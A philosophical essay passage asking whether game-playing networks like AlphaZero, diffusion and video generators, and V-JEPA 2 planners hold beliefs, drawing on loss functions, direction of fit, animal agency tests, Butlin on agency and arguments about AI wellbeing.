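Only the first term of AlphaZero's loss, $(z - v)^2$, compares an output of the network with the result of a game. Suppose AlphaZero's training games include 100 from positions that the network can't tell apart, and that the player to move wins 62 and loses 38. The network has to give all of these positions the same evaluation $v$, so the average of the first term is

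$$0.62(1 - v)^2 + 0.38(-1 - v)^2 = (v - 0.24)^2 + 0.9424$$

This is smallest when $v = 0.24$, the average result. Because these games have no draws, the evaluation corresponds to a win probability of $(1 + 0.24)/2 = 0.62$.

If training had penalized the size of the error instead of its square, the average penalty would have been $0.62(1 - v) + 0.38(1 + v) = 1 - 0.24v$, which is smallest when $v = 1$. The best output would then have been "certain win" for a position that the player loses 38 per cent of the time.

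Squared error is also the basis of the Brier score, a rule for paying forecasters. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* describes a version in which a forecaster who announces a probability $x$ receives $1 - (1 - x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1 - x^2$ if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 0.62 can expect about 76 cents for announcing 0.62, but only 62 cents for announcing 1. The rule therefore rewards people for reporting their real credences. The first term of AlphaZero's loss is four times the corresponding Brier penalty. But a forecaster already has a credence and decides whether to report it, whereas training produces AlphaZero's evaluation. The resemblance shows that accuracy is the standard for the evaluation, but not that there is a separate credence behind it.

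Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, would probably call the evaluation a "predictive belief". Their examples include a program's estimate that a patient has a 75 per cent chance of having some condition. They add that little would be lost by calling such states "belief-like" instead.

It isn't obvious how truth can be the standard for a number like 0.62. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish having a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99 per cent chance that it is. Similarly, AlphaZero's evaluation might be a credence of 0.62 that the player to move will win this game, which can be closer to the truth or further from it but isn't true or false. Or it might be a belief that the player to move wins 62 per cent of games from positions like this one, which is true if the percentage is right. Training doesn't determine which it is, because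 the same output is best either way.

On both readings, the evaluation is about self-play, as KataGo's may be. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on games in which the program chose partly at random among the moves its search proposed. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, trained on positions from several recent rounds of self-play, according to *Learning to Play*, so the results came from more than one version of the program. An evaluation of 0.24 is therefore about something like "the player to move will win if recent versions of the program play both sides".

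This is very different from a claim about perfect play. If both sides played perfectly, every Go position would be a certain win or a certain loss, so the right value would always be +1 or −1. Silver and colleagues mention that chess players generally believe perfect play leads to a draw, which would make the right value of the starting position 0. But if White won more often than Black in AlphaZero's own games, training would push the position's value for White above 0. Training never compared the 0.24 with the result of perfect play, though someone could still read it as an uncertain opinion about that result.

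Within its narrow subject, AlphaZero's evaluation is more plausibly held to a standard of truth than most of Hofweber and colleagues' exceptions are. A human rater can reward a false answer by mistake, but the rules of chess determine who has won, and the program applies them correctly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) accurately describes the game results as "ground-truth labels".

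Training doesn't reward the evaluation only for helping AlphaZero win, either. Suppose the network overrated White by 0.1 in every position. The search mainly compares moves with each other, so the same error in every evaluation would largely cancel out and hardly affect AlphaZero's moves. But if the evaluations had been exact before, training would penalise the change by adding 0.01 to the average of the first term.

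The third term in the loss, $c\|\theta\|^2$, complicates this slightly, because it trades some accuracy for smaller weights. In a toy network whose only weight is its output, the evaluation with the lowest loss would be $0.24/(1 + c)$ instead of 0.24, or 0.20 when $c = 0.2$. Truth is still the standard, though. According to *Learning to Play*, the penalty is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training games that don't carry over to new ones. Scientists who prefer simple theories also accept a slightly worse fit to their data in order to get new cases right.

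The loss does not directly measure the accuracy of the states that lead up to the evaluation. Training adjusts a state that represents the king as safe only according to its effect on the outputs, so the argument from training is stronger for these states than for the evaluation. A state that exaggerated every threat to the king might not make the outputs less accurate if later layers corrected for the exaggeration. The evaluation could therefore meet the condition even if a state about the king's safety failed it.

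### Matching a search

AlphaZero's move probabilities come from the same network but have to meet a different standard. The second term of the loss, $-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$, compares them with the results of the search. Suppose the search spends 70 per cent of its visits on one move and 30 per cent on another. If the network gives the moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the second term is about 0.61. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it rises to about 0.76, even if the first move is the only good one.

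The 0.7 is therefore correct if the search would give that move 70 per cent of its visits, whether or not the search is right about the position, so it is not a credence that the move is best. If the search gives few visits to a strong sacrifice, training pushes the policy to give that sacrifice a low probability too. Copying the search tends to improve the network's moves because the search usually plays better than the network alone, but the loss doesn't measure how good a move is.

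The network's probabilities could be read as beliefs about what the search will do. But they also direct the search towards some moves and away from others, so they look at least as much like inclinations to play the favoured moves. The original AlphaGo's first policy network learned to match human experts, so it should give a high probability to a mistake that experts often make.

### The average of possible pictures

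Training for diffusion models normally penalises the squared error of the network's estimate of the noise. Since the noisy picture and the noise level are known, this estimate also determines an estimate of the original picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Imagine a picture with a single pixel, which is either black (−1) or white (+1). Given the noisy version, suppose the original was black with probability 0.7 and white with probability 0.3. The average squared error is

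$$0.7(-1 - \hat{x}_0)^2 + 0.3(1 - \hat{x}_0)^2 = (\hat{x}_0 + 0.4)^2 + 0.84$$

The best estimate is therefore −0.4, a dark grey, although the original was certainly not dark grey. In a larger picture, if a ball was probably on the left but might have been on the right, the best estimate would show a faint ball on the left and a fainter one on the right.

AlphaZero's evaluation is also an average, and a value of 0.24 matches neither a win nor a loss. But people read that evaluation as an average, and the search uses it as one. The denoiser's estimate has the form of a picture, so it could be read as "the original looked like this". On that reading, training has taught the network to produce an estimate that is false of every possible original. The estimate can be exactly right if it instead means "this is the average of the pictures that the original might have been".

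It is odd to attribute a belief about the average to a network, but such a belief would explain some of the network's behaviour. As the noise decreases, fewer originals remain possible and the estimate becomes sharper. If the single pixel's probability of being white rises to 0.95, the best estimate becomes 0.9, nearly white.

A more serious difficulty arises when the generator makes a new picture. In training, a real picture lies under the noise, and the estimate can be closer to it or further away. When the program starts from pure noise, there is no original to compare the estimate with. The estimate can still be right or wrong about what would have been under such noise if it had come from a training picture, but that concerns the training data, not the picture on the screen. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem, because the games it plays in actual use also have results.

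### The world or videos of it

Suppose a generator learns from feature films, cartoons and news reports. When someone steps off a cliff, they fall at once in 60 per cent of the clips and hang in the air for a moment in the other 40 per cent, all of which are cartoons. The generator then has to remove the noise from one of these clips, which is so noisy that its style is invisible. The best estimate is a blend, with a weight of 0.6 on falling at once. A generator that was certain the person would fall at once would be right about people and cliffs, but training would move its estimate towards the blend.

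If the style is visible, a good generator should make people fall at once in news clips and hang in the air in cartoons. An observer can't tell from the clips alone whether this reflects a belief about falling or one about videos. The training objective better supports attributing a belief about videos, because it scores cartoons and news reports in the same way, without marking falling as the truth and hanging as the exception.

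A video can also be true to the world in different ways. A feature film in which a hero flies tells a false story, but it may accurately record an actor hanging on wires. A generator that learned from such clips could be right about what happens on film sets and wrong about what happens to people without wires. Cartoons don't record anything falling or hanging.

Hofweber and colleagues' third exception would cover a generator whose designers chose clips because they showed what really happens. Engineers might train one on footage from a robot's camera to predict what the camera will show after each movement. They would have a reason to leave out cartoons and tricks, and a false prediction would be a failure even if it looked convincing. Such a generator has a much better claim to having states whose standard is truth. A generator whose designers chose clips for variety and good looks doesn't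 have the same claim, even if it is called a world model.

The training objective of encoders such as V-JEPA 2 is tied less directly to the world. They learn to match the numbers that a copy of themselves produces, much as AlphaZero's policy learns to match a search. A prediction is correct if it matches those numbers, whatever they leave out. If the copy produced the same numbers for a hidden ball and an empty space, a prediction could be perfect without distinguishing the two.

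### Continuing a clip and drawing an elephant

The same generator can perform tasks with different standards. Given the first three seconds of a real film of dominoes falling towards a rubber duck, it produces an ending. That ending can be straightforwardly wrong, because the real dominoes fell in a particular way.

If the prompt is "a purple elephant on a beach", a grey elephant would be a mistake, even though real elephants are grey, because the user asked for a purple one. Generating the picture is much closer to imagining than to believing, since being false is no defect in something imagined. The prompt works like an assumption that someone adopts for a story and drops when the story is over.

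Even so, imagining usually draws on beliefs. A person who imagines a purple elephant will probably give it a trunk and four legs, because they believe elephants have them. A generator's purple elephant may also have a trunk, and its shadow may fall on the side away from the sun. These details are better candidates for belief than the colour, since the prompt said nothing about them. But a user who wanted the elephant to look like a toy wouldn't mind if the legs were wrong, and if the generator had been trained on pictures of toys, its developers would have intended the legs to be wrong.

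The example of the student imagining Waterloo suggests that continuing a real clip might not involve belief either. The clip's ending should be accurate, as should the student's picture of the battle, but the student doesn't believe something merely by picturing it. If the picture is accurate, that's because of the student's separate beliefs about the battle. The corresponding place to look for beliefs in a generator is the stored information that shapes its pictures. The evidence that generators contain information about motion and gravity doesn't show whether that information has truth as its standard, because it could equally be about how things move in videos.

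A person can usually tell whether they are predicting or pretending, but the generator might have no internal way to distinguish the two. If its states are the same whether the opening frames come from a real film or an invented scene, only its users distinguish prediction from make-believe. Researchers could look for a state that marks a clip as a record of something real, and change it to see whether the generator becomes more likely to produce an impossible ending. Finding such a state would make it more plausible that the generator takes some clips to be true, though the state might only mark a documentary style.

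### Usefulness in evolution and in training

One objection to the argument from training is that it seems to apply to people. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* points out that humans are partly the product of selection for genetic fitness and track the truth as a by-product, at least in some areas. If a state's standard comes from the overall target of the process that shaped it, human states should be correct when they help people reproduce. A false belief that helped people reproduce wouldn't be defective, so by the same argument it wouldn't be a belief.

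Hofweber and colleagues could answer that perception has the more specific function of being accurate. But if natural selection gave it that function, it did so because accurate perception helped animals survive. Accuracy would then be the standard for perception even though it serves another end, and there seems to be no reason the same couldn't happen in training. This is a strong objection to their claim that even an accurate world model can't consist of beliefs, though it applies only to states that became part of the network because they were accurate.

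Evolution may have made people too ready to see predators, and people may overestimate their own popularity. The handout raises these useful errors as objections to Velleman, who replies that such states are still beliefs as long as truth-seeking processes also influence them. Someone who mistakes a branch for a snake, for example, will normally correct the belief after a closer look. By the same reasoning, a network's world model could include a few useful falsehoods and still contain beliefs.

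In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) gives a biological account of belief that needs no special rule that people ought to believe the truth. On this account, the function of a desire is to bring about some result, such as getting food. The function of a belief is to help whichever desires are active select actions that will satisfy them, not to bring about a result of its own. To help, it has to carry information about the surroundings. Papineau adds that having a biological function doesn't make anything valuable. Some hormones function to make people aggressive, but it doesn't follow that people ought to be aggressive.

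Papineau even denies that there is always something wrong with a false belief. There may be nothing wrong with a false opinion about how many blades of grass are on a lawn if nobody will ever rely on it. Papineau imagines "schmelievers", whose states track the truth and guide action just as beliefs do, but who have no general rule in favour of truth. Game-playing networks might be like them. If so, their lack of such a rule would matter much less than whether their states have the function of fitting the facts. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* also rejects the idea that belief aims at truth, and proposes that evidence of truth constrains belief without giving it an aim.

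### When accuracy is the means

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) objects to a simpler argument, that language models can't have beliefs because all they do is predict the next word. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies and uses them to make a profit. Likewise, a network might track the truth because doing so helps it predict. Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that predicting text puts no direct pressure on a network to represent the truth, but deny that this settles whether the network represents it.

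The investor example is less effective against Hofweber and colleagues, who already accept that an accurate world model may be useful. Suppose the investor buys shares because of a false rumour, and the price rises for some other reason. The belief was profitable but still defective, because it was false. The example shows that beliefs can serve a goal other than truth. But truth was the standard for the investor's beliefs before the investor started trading, whereas only training can give a network's states a standard.

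Velleman rejects usefulness as the aim of belief for a similar reason. If belief aimed at success, nobody could explain what is wrong with a false belief that succeeds. For networks, the relevant cases are therefore states that are false but useful. If a state is useful because it is false, as with the exploding cars, training will preserve it, and there is little reason to call it defective. If it is useful only because its errors are rare, as with a Go network's misjudgement of rings, there is a better case that it was supposed to be accurate and has failed.

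How closely truth and success go together varies from one network to another. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* lists strategic board games among the situations that push agents towards accurate beliefs. In Othello, a wrong idea of which tiles belong to whom will often make an illegal move look legal, so a false idea of the board also tends to lead to failure. But the paper also cites models in which agents gain an evolutionary advantage by misperceiving the payoffs of an interaction, and others that describe when an agent does better by not learning from its environment. It concludes that whether a language model has beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

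For language models, some of the evidence favours accuracy as a means. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that the internal states of large models distinguish well between true and false statements, and that shifting activations along the directions its probes found reliably changes the models' behaviour. A comparable test of a video generator would need clips in which realism and resemblance to the training data conflict, such as the exploding car. If the generator had one state representing real cars as unlikely to explode and a separate one for what happens in films, its objective alone wouldn't explain this, and it would be evidence of a concern with truth. The first state would be of little use to a generator trained mostly on films.

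### Purpose and history

The premise that a state's standard comes from what it is supposed to achieve can also be doubted. Shah and Velleman say that one of them used to derive the standard of truth from how beliefs form and change, but gave this up after the other objected. They now say that how a state is regulated doesn't necessarily determine how it ought to turn out. They treat the standard as a separate part of the concept of belief, which people apply whenever they classify a state as a belief.

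If they are right, nobody can read a state's standard directly from a loss function to show that the state is or isn't a belief. But an observer can't make a state a belief just by holding it to the standard of truth. The state must also respond to the truth, and whether it does is a fact about the network. AlphaZero's evaluation still does well on this account, because training repeatedly adjusted it to match real results.

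Velleman's theory, like function-based theories of content, has difficulty with believers who lack the right history. The handout's counterexample is a world that came into existence only fifteen years ago, already containing people like us. Velleman could keep the theory by denying that these people have beliefs, but that is hard to accept. If people can have beliefs without the right history, the wrong history is a weaker reason to deny that a network has them.

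Hofweber and colleagues' exception for selected data makes a network's history matter even more. Suppose two companies train generators on the same clips, with the same starting weights and random choices. One company chose the clips because they accurately recorded real events, and the other because they were cheap. The finished networks are identical and will produce the same pictures for the same inputs. But on Hofweber and colleagues' view, the first might have beliefs about falling objects while the second has none.

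They could defend this by pointing out that functions often depend on history. One of two identical stones can be a paperweight because someone made it into one, while the other just rolled down a hill. But people attribute beliefs largely to explain what a believer does, and the companies' reasons for choosing their clips explain nothing about what either network does once its weights are fixed.

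## The role of belief in guiding action

Under the sixth condition, a state is a belief only if it guides action by combining with what the believer wants. For example, someone who believes there is a beer in the fridge will usually go to the fridge if they want one, but might stay out of the kitchen if they are trying to stop drinking.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire by their role in guiding action, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss his definitions in *AI Wellbeing*. People believe something if they are inclined to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it and their other beliefs were true. They desire something if they are inclined to act in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true. Most philosophers think belief also requires something inside the believer. Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly every theory explains belief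 and desire through some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act.

According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is supposed to make the world fit it. Elizabeth Anscombe's example is a shopper with a list and a detective who writes down what the shopper buys. If either list doesn't match what is in the trolley, the shopper should change the trolley's contents, while the detective should change the list.

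A state can affect behaviour without playing either role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a case from Dennis Stampe in which a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and the belief makes them so nervous that they double-fault. The belief caused the fault, but not by helping the player get anything they wanted. The sixth condition therefore requires more than the use condition for representation. Kneifl and colleagues made a generated ball roll right by editing a generator's activity. This showed that a state affected the clip, but the generator wasn't trying to get the ball anywhere.

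McGinn, in *Belief, Desire, and Action*, thinks that not every action has to come from a belief and a desire. On this view, philosophers have generalised too far from actions that involve reasoning about means and ends, and some actions need no belief about how to get a result. If that's right, a network's choice of move could be an action even if no belief led to it.

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality*, the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, a species rooted to the ground and by nature unable to do anything. They have sensations and thoughts, and they care a great deal about the weather. One might believe that rain is coming and hope that it holds off. If such creatures are possible, belief doesn't require an ability to act, and a network that only predicts could perhaps have beliefs too.

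One reply is that the Weather Watchers still have most of what belief involves. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats a belief as a large set of dispositions to act, have certain experiences and draw certain conclusions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge, for example, would be surprised to find none. The Weather Watchers have the experiences and draw the conclusions, and because they are unable to act, their failure to act doesn't count against their having beliefs. Schwitzgebel says that if they lacked the other dispositions too, there would be no reason to regard them as believers.

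This reply makes the example much less useful for defending a video predictor. The Weather Watchers seem like believers largely because they feel and think, and nobody has shown that a video predictor feels anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson also holds that a belief about anything requires consciousness, so his view can't support the claim that unconscious networks can have beliefs.

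One could also say that the Weather Watchers have dispositions to act but that something always blocks them. In *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans*, Schwitzgebel (2017) defends this kind of answer by imagining a planet whose inhabitants guard its only patch of water so carefully that a membrane seals any sugar cube that falls in. The sugar never dissolves, but it is still soluble. Likewise, a Weather Watcher might be disposed to shelter from the rain but have no way to do it.

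Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that if a disposition can have conditions as broad as "if they were able to", anyone with a desire automatically counts as having a disposition to satisfy it. The same problem arises with networks. A video predictor would guide a robot's movements if engineers connected it to a robot and a planner, but this doesn't show that it has beliefs. A barometer connected to a suitable autopilot would guide a ship, and it would still have no beliefs about storms.

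In judging whether a system is disposed to guide action, it seems reasonable to count only conditions that leave the system itself unchanged. AlphaGo's value network was built to inform a search, so it keeps this disposition when the search is switched off, just as a sugar cube stays soluble when sealed away from water. A generator that has never been connected to a planner is more like a material that would dissolve only if it were first turned into sugar. The line between these cases is blurry, but without it almost any source of information would count as having beliefs.

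### Two tests for animals

Animals can't say why they do things, and behaviour that looks purposeful may be a fixed response. In an experiment Wayne Hershberger reported in 1986, hungry chicks chased a food cup that moved in the same direction as they did, at twice their speed. To reach the food, a chick had to walk away and let the cup catch up. The chicks mostly kept running towards it. They may have wanted the food, but they don't seem to have been running because they believed that running would get it.

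Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson (1990), in *The Intentionality of Animal Action*, proposed two tests for whether a belief and a desire explain what an animal does. The first is whether the animal changes its behaviour when the action stops producing its result. If it acts because it believes that the action works, it should stop when the action no longer works. The second is whether the animal changes its behaviour when the result loses its value. A rat that presses a lever because it wants sugar should press less after sugar has made it ill.

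For the second test, experimenters pair the sugar with illness away from the lever, then let the rat press without delivering any sugar, so that it can't learn directly that pressing now leads to something nasty. If it presses less from the start, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that the lever gives sugar and that sugar is bad. Dickinson and others found that rats do this, but that after much longer training they tend to keep pressing, apparently out of habit.

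*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes work by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats could press a lever for sugar-water or pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats later became thirsty, they behaved as if they didn't realise that sugar-water would be especially satisfying, unless they had already drunk it while thirsty. So even a rat that passes the second test may need to experience a result's new value before acting on it.

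### Game players and the two tests

A policy network with fixed weights fails both tests. Its move probabilities would stay the same if the rules of capture changed, and its input contains no information about whether winning still matters. Its preference for a killing move is closer to the overtrained rat's habit, though Leela's policy network might take future moves into account within a single pass and still fail both tests.

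Learning from rewards doesn't guarantee success on the second test. In Q-learning, a method that Butlin describes, an agent stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, it moves this estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new state, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

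Suppose such an agent can press a lever to enter a room with sugar-water worth 10, or pull a chain to enter a room with pellets worth 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its estimates settle at 9 for the lever and 5.4 for the chain. Experimenters then put it straight into the sugar room several times and penalise drinking, until it learns that its best option there is to do nothing, for a reward of 0. When they return it to the lever and chain, its estimates are still 9 and 5.4, so it presses the lever. If each press moves the lever's estimate a tenth of the way towards its new value of 0, the agent needs five presses before it prefers the chain.

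An agent that learns a model can do better. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each state. It chooses an action by looking several steps ahead. After the penalties, only the entry for drinking sugar-water has to change. The next time the agent considers the lever, it can combine "the lever leads to the sugar room" with "there is nothing worth having there" and pull the chain instead. It can also pass the first test if it keeps updating its tables.

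AlphaZero's search works from the rules, so it passes the first test within the part of the game it searches. But if a rule changed, the value network would still evaluate positions at the edge of the search tree as if the old rule applied.

Suppose a programmer changes the search to score a loss as +1 and a win as −1. AlphaZero would still play well for a hundred moves, because it would rely on an evaluation that favours winning positions. Near the end of the game, where the search reaches final positions, it would start trying to lose. Reversing the sign of every evaluation wouldn't fully fix this, because the value network learned from games in which both sides were trying to win.

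MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of each game instead of being given the rules. The model is therefore more plausibly the program's own, but it is also harder to correct while the weights are fixed. If the rules changed, MuZero would keep planning under the old rules until it was trained further, whereas a programmer could give the new rules directly to AlphaZero's search.

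These results support attributing beliefs to the whole program more than to its policy network. In a program that searches, "this move captures the corner group" and "capturing the group wins" can contribute separately to a choice, and changing either one changes the move. A programmer's edit differs from a rat's discovery that sugar made it ill, and AlphaZero cannot discover that its goal has changed. This limits how the program acquires beliefs and desires, but once the edit is made, the search uses it in the way the tests require.

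### Butlin on agency

Butlin thinks that something can be an agent without reasoning about its next action. He starts from Dretske's view that an action is behaviour controlled by thought, and that learning has to establish this control, as when a bird learns to peck at red pellets.

AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, also meets Dretske's requirement. Training connects a pattern of activity to the label "panda" because the pattern occurs with pictures of pandas. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. A program that learns an Atari game by trial and error meets this condition, since an action that scores nothing now may lead to a high score later. AlexNet doesn't meet it, because its answer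 about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

On this view, two networks that make the same moves can differ in whether they are agents. AlphaGo's first policy network learned to imitate human experts, and Butlin denies that networks that only imitate are agents, even when the behaviour they imitate is excellent. A duplicate of that network, trained further by playing to win, counts as an agent. It remains one after its weights stop changing, because that training still explains its moves.

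AlphaZero is a less obvious case, but it should qualify as an agent because its training as a whole was sensitive to the consequences of its moves. Those moves led to new positions, and the results of the games changed the evaluations that guided later searches. This learning matters because Butlin says that planning with a model the programmer supplies is not enough for agency. AlphaZero's policy learns to match a search, which looks like mimicry, but the search is AlphaZero's own.

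Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search forward with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. This fits the two animal tests well. A Q-learning agent presses the lever because of its history, whereas an agent that searches can press it because of the result it now expects.

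Diffusion models don't meet Butlin's condition. While generating a picture, the program feeds each result back to the network, so the network's outputs affect its later inputs. But ordinary training scores each estimate of the noise separately and never rewards an estimate for making the next one easier. Butlin makes the same point about language models that have learned only to predict the next word, although people use them to write long texts.

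This account has the same drawback as Hofweber and colleagues' exception for selected data, because it depends on history. Butlin accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance, would not at first be an agent. Tests of how a system currently works seem more useful than its history for deciding whether a state plays the role of a belief.

### Whether a win estimate is a belief or a desire

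A game-playing program's estimate of its chance of winning could seem to be as much a desire as a belief, because winning is the program's goal. A high evaluation represents a position as likely to lead to a win, and it also makes the program more likely to choose moves that lead to that position. Some philosophers hold that a single state can both represent the world and motivate action, and call such states "besires".

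One reason to doubt that the evaluation is a desire to win is that it falls when the program is losing. If AlphaZero's evaluation drops from 0.6 to −0.9, its expectation of winning has fallen sharply. If the number measured how much AlphaZero wanted to win, it would now want to win less, but the search still looks for the best chance as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general argument from David Lewis, who showed that treating a desire as a belief that something is good leads to inconsistencies in standard decision theory, because rational beliefs and rational desires change in different ways.

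The way the search uses the evaluation also counts against the idea. AlphaZero's network evaluates each position for the player to move. After White has moved, a high evaluation favors Black, so the search reverses its sign when choosing White's move. The same number therefore counts against the position for White and in favor of it for Black. This is how a belief works, since people with opposite desires can use the same belief for opposite ends.

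But the evaluation isn't completely neutral. In chess it counts a certain draw as worth the same as equal chances of winning and losing, which is a judgement about what matters. Suppose a program instead estimated the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately, as many of Leela's networks do. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw $d$, the value of a position is

$$P(\text{win}) + d\,P(\text{draw}) - P(\text{loss})$$

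If the value of a draw, $d$, is 0, a certain draw is worth the same as a position with a 40 per cent chance of winning, 20 per cent of drawing and 40 per cent of losing: both are worth 0. A player who needs a win to take the tournament might set $d = -1$, which makes the certain draw worth −1 and the gamble worth −0.2. A player who only needs a draw might set $d = 1$, which makes the draw worth 1 and the gamble worth 0.2. Changing these preferences doesn't change the probabilities, so this design separates something like credences from something like desires, which AlphaZero's training combined in one number.

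So the evaluation is mostly belief-like, with a fixed preference about draws built in. The desire to win, if the program has one, is in the scores for finished games and in the search's rule of choosing the best move for whichever player's turn it is. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* warns against identifying an agent's goal with its reward signal, because training can leave the agent wanting something else that usually accompanied reward.

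Whether AlphaZero desires to win depends on the theory of desire. On the most widely held theory, desiring something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and AlphaZero's search has such a disposition. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, desiring something means using representations of it to drive reward-based learning. AlphaZero would then stop desiring to win when its training ended, because it would no longer be learning. This is an odd result if the purpose of attributing the desire is to explain its moves.

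### Video predictors that plan

V-JEPA 2 began as an encoder that learned from video without controlling anything. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Mahmoud Assran and colleagues made it part of a planner. They kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, with records of how the arms moved. The predictor learned to estimate how the encoder's output would change after a given movement.

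To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired outcome, such as a cup in a new place. If $z$ is the encoder's summary of the current view, $z_g$ its summary of the goal picture and $P$ the predictor, the planner looks for movements $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that make

$$\| P(z, a_1, \dots, a_T) - z_g \|$$

as small as possible. The arm carries out the first movement, looks again and makes a new plan. Assran and colleagues used the system to move objects in two laboratories that had contributed no training data.

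The encoder responds to a picture of a cup exactly as it did before the planner was built, but now its response, combined with a goal, helps determine where the arm goes. If the encoder places the cup too far to the left, the gripper will close on empty air. Given a different goal picture, the same encoder state will lead the arm somewhere else. On the functional-role view, then, the state can become a belief without changing internally, just as a banknote can stop being legal tender without changing physically.

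A cautious description is that the encoder supplied representations and the combined system may have beliefs. Someone who thinks belief must be intrinsic could object that the encoder's states were beliefs all along and only now guide action. This objection has the same difficulty as the barometer example. Training the predictor also gave the system new information about how the robot's movements change what it sees.

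The planner does well on the second animal test, since people can change its goal by changing a picture, but it does badly on the first. If someone rewired the arm so that commands to go left moved it right, the fixed predictor would still predict leftward movement. The planner could track the arm's position by taking a new image after each step, but it would not learn what its commands now do.

The planner carries out very few of the movements it considers, so most of what it computes is closer to supposition than to belief, as with the positions in AlphaGo's search tree. Its estimate of the present scene and its stored information about what would follow from each movement are better candidates for belief.

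The states of image and video generators can also guide action. In PAN 2, a diffusion network generates clips of predicted outcomes. Its states guide action if the language model compares these clips and drops an action because the clip shows a bad outcome, but not if the clips only illustrate a plan the language model has already chosen.

Using a generator for planning would also help answer the earlier question of whether its states are about falling objects or about videos. If a robot lets go of a real cup because the generator predicted that the cup would hang in the air, the cup falls and breaks. The prediction was then wrong for the purpose of planning, regardless of what the training clips showed.

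### From desires to wellbeing

Belief matters morally mainly because of its connection with desire. A system with desires can perhaps be better or worse off depending on whether it gets what it wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use this idea to argue that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main examples are language agents, programs that combine a language model with files recording observations, goals and plans. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town of such agents, called Smallville, in 2023. One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of belief and desire apply to such an agent. On one popular theory of wellbeing, an individual's life goes well to the extent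 that their desires are satisfied, so things could go well or badly for the party planner. They don't claim to have proved this, but they think the uncertainty should change how people treat AI systems.

They also say that, on theories like Stalnaker's, a simple reinforcement learner could have beliefs. The argument could therefore extend to AlphaZero, whose desire to win would be satisfied by winning. But AlphaZero trained by playing millions of games against itself. If a single subject played both sides, every decisive game both satisfied and frustrated its desire. If there were two subjects, they had the same weights and existed only for the length of a game. This suggests that AlphaZero's "desire to win" is a preference for whichever side the program is currently considering, and it's hard to see whose life satisfying that preference could improve, though this doesn't refute the theory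 of wellbeing.

A stricter version of the theory would also exclude some dispositions to act. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, with no interest in hearing them. Chris Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction contributes to wellbeing, not a bare disposition like this man's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the idea that a disposition counts as genuine attraction if it comes from reasoning towards basic goals. If that were enough, AlphaZero with its search would be a stronger candidate for wellbeing than its policy network alone, which resembles the man with the radios.

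Butlin's work gives reasons to require more than a written goal and suitable behaviour before attributing a goal to an agent. A language model that has learned only to predict text hasn't learned to produce words for their effects. Butlin allows that a chatbot built on such a model could act instrumentally if it also evaluated possible futures and used those evaluations to choose what to say. So AlphaZero's history of learning to win gives it a fairly secure goal, but a sentence in a file stating that an agent wants a party doesn't establish that the agent has that goal.

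But having a goal may not be enough for moral status. Butlin says in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, is arguably sufficient for moral status and may be necessary. Butlin starts from the idea that these experiences represent things as good or bad. One question this raises is what a state needs in order to do that. AlphaZero's search treats the same evaluation of a position as good for one player and bad for the other, which casts doubt on whether the evaluation itself represents the position as good. Nothing known about the network suggests that the evaluation feels like anything in either case.

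## Inference and revision in the light of evidence

People rely on a great deal of information that they can't reason with. English speakers immediately notice that a sentence is ungrammatical, often without knowing which rule it breaks. Their brains probably store the rule in some form, and this stored state helps produce the belief that the sentence is wrong. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that the stored state is not a belief. The seventh condition, which requires a belief to take part in inference and to change in the light of evidence, would exclude it.

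### States locked inside one process

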